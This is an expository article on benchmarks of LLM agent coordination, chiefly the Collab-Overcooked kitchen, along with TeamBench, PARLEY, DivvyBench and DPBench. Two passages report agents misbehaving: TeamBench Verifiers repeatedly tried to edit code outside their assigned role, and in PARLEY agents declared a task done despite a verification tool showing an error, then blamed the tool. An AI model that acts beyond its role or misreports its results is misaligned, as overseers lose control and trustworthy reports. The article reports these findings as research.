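# Benchmarks of LLM Coordination on Asymmetric, Partially Observed Tasks of Rising Complexity

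## How a two-agent coordination benchmark works: the Collab-Overcooked kitchen

A coordination benchmark for language models is a standard test that gives two or more AI agents a task none of them can finish alone and measures how well they finish it together. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text, and developers increasingly run these models in teams. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on which roughly 10,000 agents collaborated. A team can fail even when every member is good at its own part, for example because one agent starts before another has finished or holds back something that only it has. A benchmark makes the problem small enough for researchers to log every action and compare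 it with what an ideal team would have done.

Collab-Overcooked is a convenient benchmark to learn from because its rules are few enough to set out almost in full. Sun, Zhang and colleagues built it at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the carmaker Li Auto, and published it in November 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Two LLM agents, Alice and Bob, work in a simulated kitchen. They have different equipment, only one has the recipe, and they must deliver one dish before time runs out.

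### Agents, episodes and coordination

A language model only produces text. A program turns that text into actions by describing the current situation to the model, reading an action from its reply, and carrying that action out. "Agent" here means the model and the program together. Chirra and colleagues similarly define a coding agent as an LLM paired with a harness, the software that lets the model edit files and run code. The same model in a different program is a different agent, and may well behave differently.

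An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting position until the agents finish or the time limit passes. At each time step, every agent takes an action, which may be to wait, and the combination is the joint action. If Alice cuts a pumpkin while Bob waits, the joint action is (cut, wait). The result depends on both actions and on everything the two did earlier. For example, Bob can pick up pumpkin slices from the counter only if Alice has already put some there.

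Coordination means managing that dependence. The survey *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) describes coordination as "the process of managing dependencies among activities", and in a benchmark the activities are the different agents' actions. Two cooks may need the same pot, for example, or may have to keep out of each other's way. In Collab-Overcooked the main dependence is supply, since Bob cooks what Alice prepares.

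The definition covers only how the actions fit together, so it does not require conversation or mutual understanding. Two fixed scripts with the right order of actions would meet it.

### The same thing in symbols

Researchers usually write cooperative tasks of this kind as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Chirra and colleagues credit the model to a 2002 paper by Bernstein and colleagues. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present joint action. "Partially observable" means that agents receive observations, which may leave out part of the state. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own action from what it has itself observed. For two agents the parts are these:

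- S is the set of possible states, with a distribution ρ₀ over the states in which an episode can start.
- A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions open to agent 1 and agent 2. A joint action is a pair a = (a₁, a₂), with one entry from each set.
- O₁ and O₂ are the sets of observations that each agent can receive.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition function, the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ after the joint action a.
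- R(s, a) is a single reward, which both agents share.
- H is the horizon, the largest number of steps in an episode, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less.

By step t, agent 1 has a private history τ₁ of its own observations and actions so far, and agent 2 has a history τ₂. Each agent's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ) gives the probability that it picks action aᵢ after history τᵢ. The team's joint policy is the product of the two:

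π(a | τ) = π₁(a₁ | τ₁) × π₂(a₂ | τ₂)

The team aims to maximize its expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where t runs from 0 to H − 1.

Most of the difficulty comes from the product. Agent 1's factor contains only τ₁, so information that only agent 2 has seen can't affect agent 1's choice until it reaches agent 1 through an observation. In this scheme, a message is an action that adds text to the next observation of the other agent, called the partner from here on. The agents share a single reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense, and selfishness can't explain the team's failures.

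*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) defines the model slightly differently, giving every agent the same set of actions. Giving each agent its own set suits Collab-Overcooked better, because Alice and Bob cannot do the same things. The kitchen's state includes where the agents stand, what they hold, what is on the counters and what each piece of equipment contains. The task also depends on the recipe, which only one agent receives directly.

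Sun and colleagues describe a task less formally, using four components: a goal in ordinary language, such as making tomato soup; a description of the environment; optional guidance, such as a recipe; and one or more reference trajectories, which list the actions of an efficient solution and are used for scoring. They do not train the agents on the kitchen before the experiments. An agent's policy is whatever the model and its surrounding program produce from the text they receive.

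### Where the kitchen comes from

*Overcooked* is a video game in which players control chefs who cook and serve dishes together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a research environment based on a simplified version of the game. The researchers designed it for reinforcement learning agents, not language models. These agents adjusted their behaviour over many episodes to earn more reward, and the study tested whether agents that had practised with copies of themselves could also play with people.

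The only dish is onion soup. A player puts three onions in a pot, the soup cooks for 20 time steps, and then someone puts it in a dish and serves it, which earns the whole team 20 points. Each player has six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or interact with whatever is directly in front. Carroll and colleagues scored teams on the reward they collected over 400 steps, in five kitchens with different floor plans:

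- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the players easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each player an easier route to some of the jobs, so that a good team divides the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring makes the players travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it.
- Forced Coordination puts the players in separate parts of the kitchen, and neither can serve a dish alone.

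The floor plan determines how much the players need each other. Gessler and colleagues point out that in Cramped Room either player can perform every step of making soup, so a partner helps but isn't necessary. In Forced Coordination, the two players occupy "separate, non-overlapping sections of the kitchen" (*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, 2023). They cannot bump into each other, but they have to agree on a joint plan because the ingredients for every soup must cross the counter between them.

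### The rules of Collab-Overcooked

Sun and colleagues extended the Forced Coordination design, in which the counter is the only thing both agents can use, with more equipment and recipes. They call the objects an agent can act on "interactive elements". Dispensers supply raw ingredients or clean dishes. Each utensil converts items according to its own table. For example, the chopping board turns a pumpkin into pumpkin slices. Agents pass items to each other over the counter and take finished dishes to the delivery location.

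| | Alice (assistant) | Bob (chef) |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive elements | ingredient dispenser, dish dispenser, chopping board, blender, counter | pot, oven, delivery location, counter |
| Actions available to both | pick up, put in utensil, place on counter, wait | pick up, put in utensil, place on counter, wait |
| Actions of its own | cut, stir | cook, bake, fill dish, deliver |
| Recipe | no | yes |

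Alice therefore has five elements and six actions, and Bob has four elements and eight actions. An agent writes each action as a short command that names the object and place, such as `pickup(apple, ingredient_dispenser)`. Neither agent's list includes directional moves, so the models do not have to steer across the grid as Overcooked-AI's players did.

Many actions have conditions, which Bob's prompt states in a few lines of code. An agent can hold only one item at a time, so it needs empty hands to pick something up. It must be holding an item to put it into a utensil. Bob can start the pot or the oven only if there is food in it, and must be holding a dish to fill it. A wait can last up to 20 steps.

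Bob can also ask Alice to do something by wrapping the action in a request, as in `request(pickup(apple, ingredient_dispenser))`, and sending a message with it. Each request covers exactly one action, so a job that takes Alice five actions requires five requests. This is clumsier than ordinary speech, but it leaves a precise record of what Bob asked for, which the benchmark uses to score asking and responding.

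At every time step, the kitchen carries out the agents' actions one after the other and broadcasts its whole state to both of them. Alice and Bob can both see, for example, that the oven is empty and that there is a pumpkin on the chopping board. But only one agent receives the recipe, which makes the procedure private task knowledge. Without the recipe, Alice can see everything that happens but not know the reason for it.

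Collab-Overcooked has 30 recipes, five at each of six complexity levels, ranging from a boiled egg to a patty made of three vegetables. Sun and colleagues gave the recipes within a level the same workflow and varied only the ingredients, so that a model's quirks about particular foods would affect the results less. In the main experiments, the time limit for each recipe is one and a half times the shortest possible completion time. If Bob delivers the wrong thing, it disappears from the kitchen, which often ruins the attempt.

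### Baked Pumpkin Soup, action by action

Baked Pumpkin Soup is a third-level recipe. Bob's copy lists one ingredient, a pumpkin, and four steps: cut the pumpkin into slices; bake the slices in the oven for three time steps; move them to the pot and cook them for three more; and fill a dish with the soup and deliver it.

Sun and colleagues publish the most efficient sequence of actions for each agent, with seven actions for Alice and nine for Bob, but they do not give the timing. The table below combines the two sequences in one possible order and adds what each action requires.

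| Agent and action | What has to be in place |
|---|---|
| Alice 1: pick up a pumpkin from the ingredient dispenser | Alice has empty hands, and has learned from Bob what to fetch |
| Alice 2: put the pumpkin on the chopping board | Alice holds the pumpkin |
| Alice 3: cut | the pumpkin is on the board |
| Alice 4: pick up the slices | the slices are on the board |
| Alice 5: place the slices on the counter | Alice holds the slices |
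| Bob 1: pick up the slices from the counter | **Alice 5** |
| Bob 2: put the slices in the oven | Bob holds the slices |
| Alice 6: pick up a dish from the dish dispenser | Alice has empty hands |
| Bob 3: bake | the slices are in the oven |
| Alice 7: place the dish on the counter | Alice holds the dish |
| Bob 4: pick up the baked slices from the oven | three time steps of baking have passed |
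| Bob 5: put the baked slices in the pot | Bob holds the baked slices |
| Bob 6: cook | the baked slices are in the pot |
| Bob 7: pick up the dish from the counter | **Alice 7**, and Bob has empty hands |
| Bob 8: fill the dish from the pot | Bob holds the dish, and the pot has at least started cooking |
| Bob 9: deliver | Bob holds the filled dish |

The entries in bold mark the two places where Bob's work depends directly on something Alice has put on the counter. Bob must wait at the start because there is nothing to bake or cook until the slices arrive, which takes Alice five actions.

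The dish is different because Bob doesn't have to wait for it. Bob has six actions to perform before needing it, including three time steps of baking, and Alice can fetch it in two actions. If Alice goes for the dish right after handing over the slices, it will be on the counter long before Bob needs it. But Alice has no recipe and may not know that this soup needs a dish. If Bob thinks of the dish only when the soup is ready, Bob has to wait while Alice gets it. They can still finish the soup, but the delay matters because the time limit is one and a half times the ideal time.

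Bob could not make up for this by taking the dish during the baking, because Bob would then have no free hand for the slices when they came out of the oven and would have to put the dish down again. Alice could fetch the dish before the pumpkin, but the slices would then reach Bob later. Sun and colleagues therefore list only one reference trajectory for this soup. Other recipes have several, for instance when two vegetables need preparing and either can go first.

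Making the soup is mostly sequential. Alice's first five actions and all nine of Bob's form a single chain of fourteen, in which each action must wait for the one before. Only the two actions with the dish can overlap with the partner's work. Splitting the labour therefore saves little time, and the agents need each other because of where the equipment stands.

Food and dishes go from Alice to Bob, while instructions go from Bob to Alice, so Bob normally has to speak before Alice makes the first move in the kitchen. The recipe Bob reads is also much less detailed than the actions Alice has to perform. The line "Cut a pumpkin into slices" takes her five actions, including putting the slices on the counter, which the recipe leaves out. It also leaves out fetching a dish. Bob has to work out both steps from the rules of the kitchen and the list of what Alice can reach.

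### The program around each model

Alice and Bob run on the same program and differ only in their prompts, which give each agent a different description of the surroundings, list of actions and task knowledge. A typical prompt is about 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A rule-based component builds each prompt by combining fixed text, such as the game rules and the required answer format, with the current state of the kitchen, the conversation so far, notes from earlier steps and, for Bob, the recipe.

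The planner calls the language model and asks for an answer in three fields: an analysis of the situation, a plan of actions, and a message to the partner, which can be empty. In one exchange printed by Sun and colleagues, the order is a baked bell pepper and the episode has just begun. Bob's observation shows both agents with empty hands, every utensil empty, and nothing on the three counter spaces within Bob's reach. In the analysis, Bob notes that only Alice can use the ingredient dispenser. Bob's plan contains two requests for Alice, to pick up a bell pepper and to place it on the counter, and the message repeats them in a sentence. Alice answers with those two actions as the plan and no message.

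When an answer contains a message, both agents enter a communication channel. They take turns speaking until one produces a marker that ends the conversation or they reach the maximum number of rounds, and then they settle their plans. Bob's prompt presents a request as code that adds an action to the partner's list, but in the printed exchanges Alice still writes her own plan, which means she can correct a faulty request. In one case, Bob asked Alice to cut a pumpkin but left out putting it on the board, and Alice included the missing step in her plan. In another, Alice copied an equally incomplete request about an eggplant unchanged, and the attempt to cut it failed.

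Fixed rules check every action before it takes effect. If an agent names an object that does not exist or tries something the kitchen does not allow at that moment, the program adds an error message to the prompt and asks the planner again, until the action is valid or the attempts run out. In an example from Sun and colleagues, Alice understood what Bob wanted, but the plan stalled because she tried to pick up a cauliflower from "dispenser" when the valid name was `ingredient_dispenser`. An observer who saw only that the cauliflower never arrived could easily mistake this for a failure of teamwork.

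An agent's memory is a log of the actions it has completed successfully. Its reflection is a set of notes on its earlier invalid actions, which the next prompt presents as lessons. Sun and colleagues call this design relatively simple and see a lot of room to improve it. Their experiments therefore test particular models inside one fairly simple program, and a better memory could change the results even if the models stayed the same.

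The prompts also contain part of the solution. Bob's prompt includes a warning that no agent can complete all the steps alone, a usual workflow in which the chef asks the assistant for ingredients and works in parallel, and a list of the actions that Alice can perform. The agents therefore do not have to invent a division of labour. The remaining task is closer to what Sun and colleagues set out to test, which is whether an agent recognises that it cannot perform a step itself, whether it communicates what it needs, and whether its partner adjusts to the request. This is a narrower skill than organising a team from nothing, but agents can still make many mistakes over the dozens of actions that the longest recipes take.

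### Why the designers divided the kitchen

The division addresses a problem that Sun and colleagues see in earlier benchmarks, which often let one agent finish a supposedly collaborative task alone. Their example is CuisineWorld, another cooking environment, where a single agent can complete many of the tasks. A high score there might mean that two agents worked together well, or that one was capable and the other didn't get in its way. Sun and colleagues checked seven earlier benchmarks for forced collaboration, meaning that no agent can finish the task alone. They found none in six and partial forced collaboration in the seventh, RocoBench. They had reason to look for this gap because they were introducing a new benchmark, but anyone can check their claim against the rules of the older ones.

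The same kind of check works on Collab-Overcooked. Sun and colleagues write in one place that the benchmark strictly requires collaboration, and in another that some cases enforce it. The list of elements shows that every dish requires it. Only Alice can use the dispenser that supplies raw ingredients, and only Bob can use the delivery location where a dish counts, so even the boiled egg has to cross the counter.

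A later paper, *Theory of Scene* (2026), shows that this depends more on the rules than on the recipes. It reuses the recipes of Collab-Overcooked but puts every station within reach of both agents, gives both of them the full recipe, and removes the request action. The agents share nothing except the visible state of the kitchen. Nearly every attempt under these rules produced a dish, whichever method controlled the agents, so the paper counts how many dishes a team delivers in 50 steps. The agents can still get in each other's way because only one can use a station at a time, but either could make the pumpkin soup alone.

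## Asymmetry: giving each agent different tools, knowledge and roles

Collab-Overcooked makes its two cooks depend on each other by giving them different abilities and knowledge. Other benchmarks also vary what the agents see, what they can say to each other, or which role they hold.

| Difference in | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One agent can perform an action that the other can't | Only Bob can bake |
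| Task knowledge | One agent has information about the goal or procedure that the other lacks | Only Bob has the recipe |
| View | The agents receive different observations of the same situation | One agent sees a map and the other doesn't |
| Role | The agents have different names or jobs | One is the leader and the other the follower |
| Means of communication | The agents differ in the messages they can send or receive | One agent cannot hear |

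In Dec-POMDP notation, two agents with different tools have different action sets, A₁ and A₂. Agents with different views receive different observations of the same state s. Task knowledge is a fact about the goal or how the environment works that only one agent receives, usually in its first prompt. An agent can have a full view but lack task knowledge, as when Alice sees the whole kitchen but has no recipe. The recipe stays the same for the whole episode, while a view changes as the agents act.

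Unequal means of communication are a special case of unequal tools and views, because sending a message is an action and receiving one is an observation. But they have a separate row because they limit how far agents can make up for their other differences by talking. For example, *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) uses teams of three in which one agent cannot hear, another cannot speak and the third cannot see.

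Role is the vaguest of the five, since a role can be just a word in a prompt. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that matters, using teams that work mostly on software problems. A Planner reads the full requirements, an Executor edits the files, and a Verifier approves or rejects the result. In one version of the experiment, only the prompts assigned these roles, and all three agents shared their tools and message history. In another, the operating system blocked each agent from files and tools that its role did not require.

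Across 400 valid runs, Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how many tasks the teams passed. But Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times when only prompts separated the roles, compared with 72 times when permissions did. Agents may therefore ignore a role given only in a prompt, and readers can't tell from the final score whether they did.

### Can one agent finish alone?

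A designer can check whether a task forces collaboration by removing each agent in turn, changing nothing else, and asking whether the remaining agent could still finish.

Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, formally define a problem as having "required cooperation" if the team can solve it but no single member can. They prove that deciding whether a problem meets this definition is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as problems grow. For a small kitchen task, though, reading the rules is enough to tell.

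Their examples also show that agents can differ without needing each other. A truck and a plane have different abilities, but if a package only has to cross town, the truck can deliver it alone. Identical agents can also need each other, as when two identical trucks stand at a depot with packages for two towns, each at the end of a one-way road. Whichever truck makes the first delivery can't come back for the second package, so the job takes both trucks. Even a "super agent", Zhang and Kambhampati's term for a single agent with all the team's abilities, would fail here because it could reach only one of the towns.

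Collab-Overcooked requires both agents because their tools differ, so only Alice can supply ingredients and only Bob can deliver the food. Asymmetric Advantages, one of the original Overcooked-AI kitchens, does not require both, since a lone player could still serve soup, though more slowly.

Withholding knowledge from an agent is less certain to make it need its partner than withholding tools, because the agent can guess what it hasn't been told, such as how to boil an egg. Kim and colleagues' "Restricted" condition can test whether an agent needs its partner's knowledge, since it gives one agent the Executor's tools but not the full requirements. If that agent does well, the task did not depend much on the Planner.

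*Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed runs of six models on 28 of the TeamBench tasks. The full team passed 13.4 percentage points more often than the restricted agent. Removing only the Planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points, and removing only the Verifier lowered it by 11 to 12. Kim and colleagues' analysis, which used one model on 155 tasks and gave partial credit, found that removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. The value of a role evidently depends on the tasks and the scoring. The work continued without the missing role in both analyses, so "forced" is too strong a word for TeamBench unless the Verifier's signature counts as part of the task. The TeamBench leaderboard does not require the signature when everything else is right.

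The test matters because it changes what a high score means. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired agents trained by reinforcement learning with people in two Overcooked-AI kitchens. They counted useful handovers, in which one player's action made the other's possible and the item ended up in a finished soup. Across teams, the correlation between reward and useful handovers was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where either player can make soup alone. Two kinds of agent, each playing with a copy of itself, both earned 120 points in Counter Circuit, but one made about ten useful handovers and the other about two.

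The high correlation in Forced Coordination is expected, since the floor plan makes every soup cross the counter. This makes the design useful because a delivered soup shows that the team handed things over, whereas a team in Counter Circuit can deliver one without doing so.

### PARLEY: four puzzles with different asymmetries

Most benchmarks use one arrangement throughout, but *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) uses four, adapted from experiments in cognitive psychology. In each puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, see the puzzle through screenshots and take turns writing to each other in ordinary language. An agent can make up to ten tool calls per turn, and the pair fails if it has not finished after 30 turns. Hernandez and Wilson ran 100 conversations per puzzle, each with a randomly chosen configuration.

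| Puzzle | Agent A | Agent B | Difference in | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangram Reference | sees a target sequence of four abstract figures | can place and submit figures | tools, task knowledge | 34% |
| Grid Coordination | can place only X | can place only O | tools | 73% |
| Scene Comparison | sees a scene with two objects removed | sees the scene with two different objects removed | view | 80% |
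| Map Task | sees the obstacles and the destination | can move | tools, view, task knowledge | 55% |

The removal test has a different result for each puzzle. In Grid Coordination, both agents see the current 3×3 grid and the pattern they have to reproduce, but one agent alone cannot finish if the pattern needs both a new X and a new O, as nearly all patterns do. In Scene Comparison, a lone agent could only guess what is missing from its own picture. In the Map Task, agent B alone might find the destination by wandering around the 5×5 grid, but not reliably within the limit.

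Success on Tangram Reference doesn't prove that agent A's descriptions worked, because agent B could solve the puzzle by elimination without them. B chooses among eight figures and, after each wrong submission, learns how many of the four positions are wrong. It could change one position at a time and see whether the number falls, which would take at most 29 submissions (one to start with, then up to seven for each position). With ten tool calls per turn, B can probably make that many.

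The success rates don't establish a ranking of asymmetries, or that a difference in view is the easiest to overcome, because the puzzles also differ in length, in how hard the pictures are to read, and in how easily words can describe what matters. Successful pairs typically needed four turns for the grid and 19 for the map. "The lamp is missing" is also a simpler message than a description of an abstract figure that closely resembles some of the alternatives. Comparing asymmetries would require keeping the puzzle the same and changing only who has what.

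Hernandez and Wilson also list success rates for people, such as 78 to 96% for describing tangrams, but call the comparison with GPT-4o "directional rather than exact". The rates for people come from earlier studies with different task formats and participants, so we can't use them to measure how far GPT-4o fell short of people on these puzzles.

### Why the pairs failed

To find out what went wrong, Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o read all 400 conversations and list the errors, including those in conversations that ended well. It found 1,621. A clustering program grouped the descriptions by similarity, first into three categories and then each of those into two:

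- Perception made up 11.6% of the errors. Agents misread a screenshot (5.6%) or reasoned badly about space (6.0%).
- Adaptation made up 36.3%. Agents lost track of what they had already tried (15.1%) or failed to act on feedback (21.2%).
- Coordination made up 52.1%. Agents failed to check their progress properly (34.7%) or sent vague or redundant messages (17.4%).

In one conversation about the grid, the verification tool showed one remaining difference, but both agents declared that the grids matched and blamed an error in the verification system.

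Failure to act on feedback most clearly distinguished unsuccessful conversations from successful ones. It appeared in 78.5% of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones. Part of that gap may reflect length, since unsuccessful conversations ran to the 30-turn limit, which gave the agents more time to repeat themselves. Poor checking was more common in the successful conversations (89.3% against 70.3%), so it can't be enough by itself to make a conversation fail.

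The categories call for caution because the same model played the puzzles and judged the play, and the researchers chose the number of categories. A single agent could also ignore a tool's report or declare success too early, so the 52.1% does not measure how often teamwork itself broke down, despite what the category names suggest.

Hernandez and Wilson then added six instructions to both agents' prompts, one for each type of error. For example, they told the agents to treat a first interpretation as a hypothesis, to change strategy after two failures and to describe things by several distinguishing features. In 200 new conversations, the success rate rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. All four puzzles improved, by 7 to 13 points, but none of the gains is statistically significant by itself.

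The gain shows that some of the failures were avoidable without changing the model. It doesn't show that the taxonomy was responsible, because no group of agents received general advice of the same length. Some of the advice is also fairly specific to the puzzles. One instruction explains that "4/4 wrong" in a tool's report means all four are wrong, and another recommends elimination, which is a good way to solve the tangram puzzle without a partner. The study tested only GPT-4o, an old model, so the rates and mix of errors describe that model and not LLMs in general.

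### What a fixed division of labour leaves out

Hard asymmetry, in which an agent cannot do its partner's job, guarantees that both agents contribute. It also settles in advance who does what, so if only one agent has an oven, the two don't have to decide who bakes.

Two cooks with equal equipment would have to decide who does what. They would have to avoid both fetching a dish while the pot is empty, and one might notice that the other has fallen behind and take over some of the work. Alice and Bob never face these problems. They can still fail by asking for the wrong thing or acting too late, and Collab-Overcooked is meant to detect those failures. But a perfect score on it does not show whether the same models could divide up a job that either of them could do.

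*Theory of Scene* describes a "symmetry trap" that makes coordination hard for copies of one model. Identical agents that act at the same moment and cannot exchange messages tend to choose the same target when they should divide the targets between them. Methods that push them to choose different targets also tend to do so when they should choose the same one.

The paper tests this in DivvyBench, a deliberately simple environment. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. In each step, both choose a ball at the same time. A light ball needs exactly one agent, so if both reach for it, neither gets it. A heavy ball needs both, so it doesn't move if only one reaches for it. The agents are copies of one model with the same prompt, except that one is labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower".

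### The chance of a collision

Suppose that the two agents ignore their labels. They see the same balls and run the same model, so at the first step they share one set of probabilities. Call the probability of choosing ball k pₖ, and let there be K balls. Each agent makes its choice independently, so the chance that they choose the same ball is

P(same) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

This sum is smallest when every ball is equally likely, where it equals K × (1/K)² = 1/K. With eight balls, the agents collide at least one time in eight, whatever model or prompt they use. The risk is higher if they prefer one ball. If each agent picks red with probability 0.65 and each of the other seven balls with probability 0.05, the risk is 0.65² + 7 × 0.05², or 44%, and it reaches 100% if both always pick red.

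With heavy balls, the agents instead want P(same) to be 1, which happens only if they all put all their probability on the same ball. A single shared habit can't work in both cases, so the agents have to recognise which one they are in.

The agents also need something to tell them apart. If the second agent has its own probabilities qₖ, the chance of a collision becomes the sum of pₖ × qₖ. This is zero if the leader chooses only from the first four balls and the follower only from the last four.

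An ideal team clears eight light balls in four steps. Two agents that choose balls with the same probabilities can do this at most 27% of the time (7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27). But DivvyBench allows ten steps. By the same arithmetic, two agents that each picked uniformly at random from the remaining balls would finish within the limit about 98% of the time, in fewer than six steps on average. The light-ball task is therefore feasible for symmetric agents. The models do badly at it because they don't randomize well. They keep choosing the same conspicuous ball, and after a collision they tend to change their choices in the same way.

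### What the agents did

The main experiments used a fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with extended reasoning switched off. The table gives the share of 150 episodes that the agents completed in each setting, under three kinds of instruction.

| Instructions | Light balls | Heavy balls | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action (ReAct) | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predict the partner, then respond (Theory of Mind) | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
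| Divide the work according to scene and label (Theory of Scene) | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Predicting the partner's choice can fail here because the partner is a copy that is making the same prediction. If each agent expects the other to take red and switches to blue, they collide on blue. The predictions were right only about 30% of the time with light balls, and more than 90% of the time with heavy balls, where the agents hardly needed them.

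Just reversing the order of one agent's target list raised ReAct's success with light balls from 40.7% to 94.7%, but cut its success with heavy balls from 96.7% to zero. The agents apparently favoured targets near the top of their lists. A difference in what agents see can therefore break the symmetry between them by accident, which can help or hurt depending on the task.

The winning instructions tell agents to work out what each target requires. If it needs everyone, they all take the first such target in a shared order. If it needs one agent, they divide the list by role. At temperature 0, which removes the randomness from a model's choices, agents with these instructions but no distinguishing label completed 0.7% of the light-ball episodes. They completed 92.7% with the labels "A0" and "A1", and all of them with "Leader" and "Follower". Ordinary agents, which lacked these instructions,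 completed no light-ball episodes at temperature 0, with or without labels. The pairs therefore needed both a way to tell themselves apart and a rule for using it. Because the instructions supply the rule, the high scores show that the model can apply a convention, but not that it can invent one.

Other work supports the general pattern. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of a model do well in games that reward matching choices, but tend to make the same choice even in games that reward different ones. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains that identical agents with identical information provably cannot get the best result in such a game without randomness, unless they act in turn or have another way to tell themselves apart.

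How badly a pair falls into the trap varies by model, though. With GPT-OSS-20B, another small open model, ReAct agents completed 92.7% of the light-ball episodes. *Theory of Scene* tested only models of about this size, so its percentages are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform. The trap would also mostly disappear if one agent could announce its choice before the other acted.

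### Cooking in the open kitchen

The same paper tested its instructions in its open version of the Collab-Overcooked kitchen, where either agent could cook alone. It measured throughput, the number of dishes delivered in 50 steps, and ran each method for 15 episodes at each of the six levels.

Averaged over the levels, ReAct pairs delivered 2.41 dishes, pairs that predicted each other delivered 3.09, and pairs with the Theory of Scene instructions delivered 3.67. The Theory of Scene advantage was largest on the easier recipes. Those pairs delivered 5.73 dishes against ReAct's 3.47 at level two, but 1.20 against 1.07 at level six. At levels four and six, another method did slightly better than both.

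The prompts still called the agents Chef and Assistant. In the reasoning that the paper prints, agents with the Theory of Scene instructions took these names to mean that the work was already divided, although either agent could have used any station. Removing the instructions about roles cut the pairs' advantage over ReAct from 67% to 45%. So the job titles partly replaced the separate equipment of the original kitchen as a way of dividing the work.

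Comparing these results with Sun and colleagues' success rates doesn't show that opening up the kitchen made the recipes easy. The open-kitchen version also removed messages and requests, gave both agents the recipe, used a newer model with different instructions, and replaced a time limit tailored to each recipe with a flat 50 steps. Any of these changes could have affected the outcome. An experiment to isolate the effect of divided equipment would have to change only which stations each agent can reach.

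## Shared observation and partial observation

Alice and Bob both see the whole kitchen, but Alice has no recipe, and neither can be certain what the other will do next. "Partial observability" can refer to any of three gaps in what an agent knows:

- Hidden state is a part of the environment that matters to the task but that the agent can't currently see, such as the inside of an oven in another room.
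- Private task knowledge is what only one agent has been told, such as the recipe.
- Uncertainty about the partner means not knowing what the other agent will do next. It can remain even when both agents see everything and know the goal.

These gaps call for different skills. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that a lone agent with a limited view has to remember what it saw earlier, while an agent in a team must also predict what the others will do. An agent without the recipe can do neither, so it has to ask, guess or wait for instructions.

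Uncertainty about what a partner will do can be enough to make a task fail. In DivvyBench, both agents saw every ball and still reached for the same one. *DPBench* (2026) uses the dining philosophers, a computer science problem in which neighbours at a round table share forks and each needs two to eat. If each takes one fork and waits for another, they deadlock and nobody eats. When agents acted simultaneously and without messages, they deadlocked in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they took turns, neither model deadlocked. Taking turns did not help Claude Opus 4.5, whose deadlock rate went from 55% to 60% because its agents kept waiting until time ran out, which also counts as deadlock.

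Some models predict their partners much better than others. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents ran into 8,511 conflicts, nearly all over goals. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on more than 90% of the conflicts in the first round. But teams using either of two Llama models took longer on average than a simple greedy method with no language model.

### What different designs hide

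*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) defines exactly when the state of the world is hidden from agents. A task has individual observability if each agent's observation is compatible with only one state of the world. In symbols, for every observation ω there is a state s such that P(ω | s′) = 0 for every other state s′. A task has collective observability if this holds for the agents' combined observations. Collective partial observability is the general case, in which even the combined observations may leave several states possible.

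Two other designs are useful to compare with the kitchen. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney, et al., 2025) splits a maze between two maps, each missing about half the cells. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu, et al., 2026) includes a grid world in which each agent sees only a small area around itself.

| Design | Hidden state | Private task knowledge | Partner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-Overcooked | none | the recipe | the partner's planned actions are on display |
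| Split maze | about half the cells on each map | none | both agents must agree on a move before it happens |
| Grid world with local windows | everything outside an agent's window | none | known only through messages or by watching a nearby partner |
| DivvyBench | none | none | unknown, since both act at once and can't talk |

The maze has collective but not individual observability, because the two maps together show every cell. The cells missing from each map never change, so an agent that has learned about one doesn't need to ask again. In the grid world, some places may be hidden from every agent, and the hidden part keeps changing as agents collect resources. Pooling what the agents currently see may not be enough, so one of them may have to explore.

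The kitchen's classification depends on whether the recipe counts as part of the state. If it doesn't, both agents have individual observability. Gessler and colleagues count it in OvercookedV2, their later version of Overcooked. By that convention, Alice can't see part of the state, but the pair has collective observability because Bob sees everything.

### How much Alice and Bob can see

At every step, Sun and colleagues give each agent a text that describes the state of the kitchen and lists the actions that each agent has planned but not yet carried out. In one printed episode, Bob could read that Alice was about to pick up a pumpkin, place it on the counter and fetch some chickpeas. The pumpkin needed cutting, so Bob could step in before she handed it over whole. Alice might still change her plan, but the list removes much of the uncertainty about what she will do.

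Collab-Overcooked therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can infer events they haven't seen. Bob never has to estimate from elapsed time whether the slices are ready, or work out from an empty counter that something has gone wrong at the chopping board, because the answer is in the prompt. Chu and colleagues likewise list the benchmark among those that largely assume global observability.

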